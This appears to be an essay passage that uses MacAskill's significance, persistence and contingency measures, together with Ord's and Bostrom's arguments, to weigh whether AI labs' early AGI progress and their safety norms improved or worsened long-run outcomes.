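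The philosopher William MacAskill's 2022 book *What We Owe the Future* judges the long-term effect of an action by three measures. Significance is how much value a state of affairs adds per year, persistence is how long it lasts, and contingency is the share of that time for which it would not have existed otherwise. MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022), in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, define them so that they multiply to give the total change in value:

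significance = change in value / change in duration

persistence = duration

contingency = change in duration / duration

Suppose that a lab releases a language model two years early, and that people go on having a model at least that good for the next 1,000 years. The persistence is 1,000 years, but only two of them depend on the lab, so the contingency is 0.2 percent. If the model is worth 10 units a year, the result is 10 × 1,000 × 0.002, or 20 units. If people have such a model for 10,000 years, the contingency falls to 0.02 percent and the result is still 20. The two extra years also come at the beginning, so the figure of 10 should reflect what an early, unreliable model was worth to its first users. (If the early release brings all later progress forward too, Ord's formula gives the value of that.)

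Now suppose a lab starts a practice that later developers inherit, such as publishing a framework for catastrophic risks. The practice might add much less value per year, but it could last longer than the lab. The numbers in the table are invented to show how the measures work.

| Effect | Significance (units per year) | Persistence (years) | Contingency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model two years early | 10 | 1,000 | 0.2% | 20 |
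| A norm that lasts, with a 30 percent chance that nobody else would have started it | 1 | 100 | 30% | 30 |
| A norm that others would have started two years later | 1 | 100 | 2% | 2 |
| A norm that the lab drops after two and a half years | 1 | 2.5 | 100% | 2.5 |

A norm can therefore be worth more than an early model, but only if it lasts and nobody else would soon have started it. Anthropic's abandoned commitment to pause belongs in the last row. The company's safety framework has done better because other labs and several governments adopted the idea. They might have done so without Anthropic, though, which lowers the framework's contingency.

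The frameworks could still become much more durable. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants the frameworks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind adopted voluntarily to become mandatory, with outside auditors, government agencies and international bodies enforcing them. Developers who had never heard of the labs' founders would then have to follow rules that began as those labs' policies.

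On Ord's curve, if better norms made every year of the 1,000-year future 1 percent better, the gain would be 55 units, about three times the gain from the two-year advancement. If the future lasted 10,000 years, the gain from better norms would be 550 units, while the advancement would still be worth 18.

But few improvements last that long, and Ord warns that somebody else would usually make them later anyway. He thinks the best candidates are improvements to values that are about to become locked in, so that nobody can change them afterwards. If whoever controls the first AGI can set its aims permanently, the norms in force then could matter for as long as humanity survives. Bad norms could last just as long, so this is a reason to think that founders' characters matter, whether their influence was good or bad.

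### Why an earlier date could help or harm

AI's founders did not advance everything at once, as in Ord's simplest case. They brought AI forward while law, politics and most other sciences carried on at their usual pace. This can change the risk of catastrophe, and Bostrom's argument implies that even a small change in risk outweighs the value of the years themselves. For each year by which AGI comes sooner:

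change in total risk = risk from less preparation + change in risk from competition − risk avoided through a smaller hardware overhang − other risks avoided

The most obvious danger of reaching AGI earlier is that people have less time to prepare, though that time also depends on when they start. If the founders brought AGI forward by two years and serious safety work forward by five, people had three more years to prepare. Manheim makes the same point in a story about a world without these labs.

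Some years of preparation are also worth more than others. Bostrom expects safety research to move fastest once researchers have the finished system to study, and he recommends reaching AGI quickly and then pausing before using it widely. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* similarly argues for giving up time now in exchange for a slower final stretch. Trading early time for later time works only if somebody slows down at the end. The founders have already used up the early years, and no leading lab now promises to pause alone.

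An earlier start also changes who is competing. If careful people had stayed out, less scrupulous companies or a military might have built AGI first, and Bostrom lists both among the ways a pause could backfire. But OpenAI and Anthropic each added a strong competitor. The order in which labs reach AGI could matter more than usual if AI starts improving itself. A lab one year ahead normally stays about one year ahead, but *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* describes how the first lab to automate its research could gain the equivalent of many years on its rivals.

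The argument from hardware overhang favours an early start. Altman (2023) wrote in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that many people at OpenAI thought it safest for AGI to come soon and then improve slowly. If AGI came soon, there would be fewer unused chips, so it couldn't improve as suddenly, and labs might find it easier to coordinate. One commenter suspected that Altman was justifying what he wanted to do anyway, and thought that releasing ChatGPT had made coordination harder. Another problem is that successful AI products persuade investors to pay for more chips, so an early start uses up some of the overhang but also adds to the supply of computing power.

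AGI might also protect humanity from other dangers, such as engineered pandemics, and each year of waiting leaves people exposed to them. Natural dangers add little to the case for speed, because Ord puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 1,000 per century. *Differential technological development* put survey estimates of various risks into a simple model and found that faster AI could easily lower the total risk of extinction. However, the result depended on numbers that are very hard to estimate, and other plausible values reversed it.

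Suppose, for example, that AGI would end other risks of 0.1 percentage points a year, leaving aside competition and overhang. If a year of preparation lowers the risk from AGI by 0.3 points, having AGI a year sooner raises the total risk by 0.2 points. If a year of preparation lowers it by only 0.02 points, having AGI a year sooner cuts the total risk by 0.08 points. Nobody can measure the value of a year's preparation well enough to tell which case is right.

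Even people inside the labs see reasons both to move quickly and to slow down. According to Kahn, Pachocki wrote in a September 2026 essay that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences, but he also hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common.

If the future lasts a million years, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.08 percentage points is worth about 800 times as much as reaching AGI a year earlier, and raising the risk by 0.2 points does about 2,000 times as much harm as the earlier year does good. A better estimate of how many months OpenAI or DeepMind saved would therefore do little to settle whether they improved the long-run future. It would help more to know whether saving those months made the arrival of AGI safer or more dangerous.
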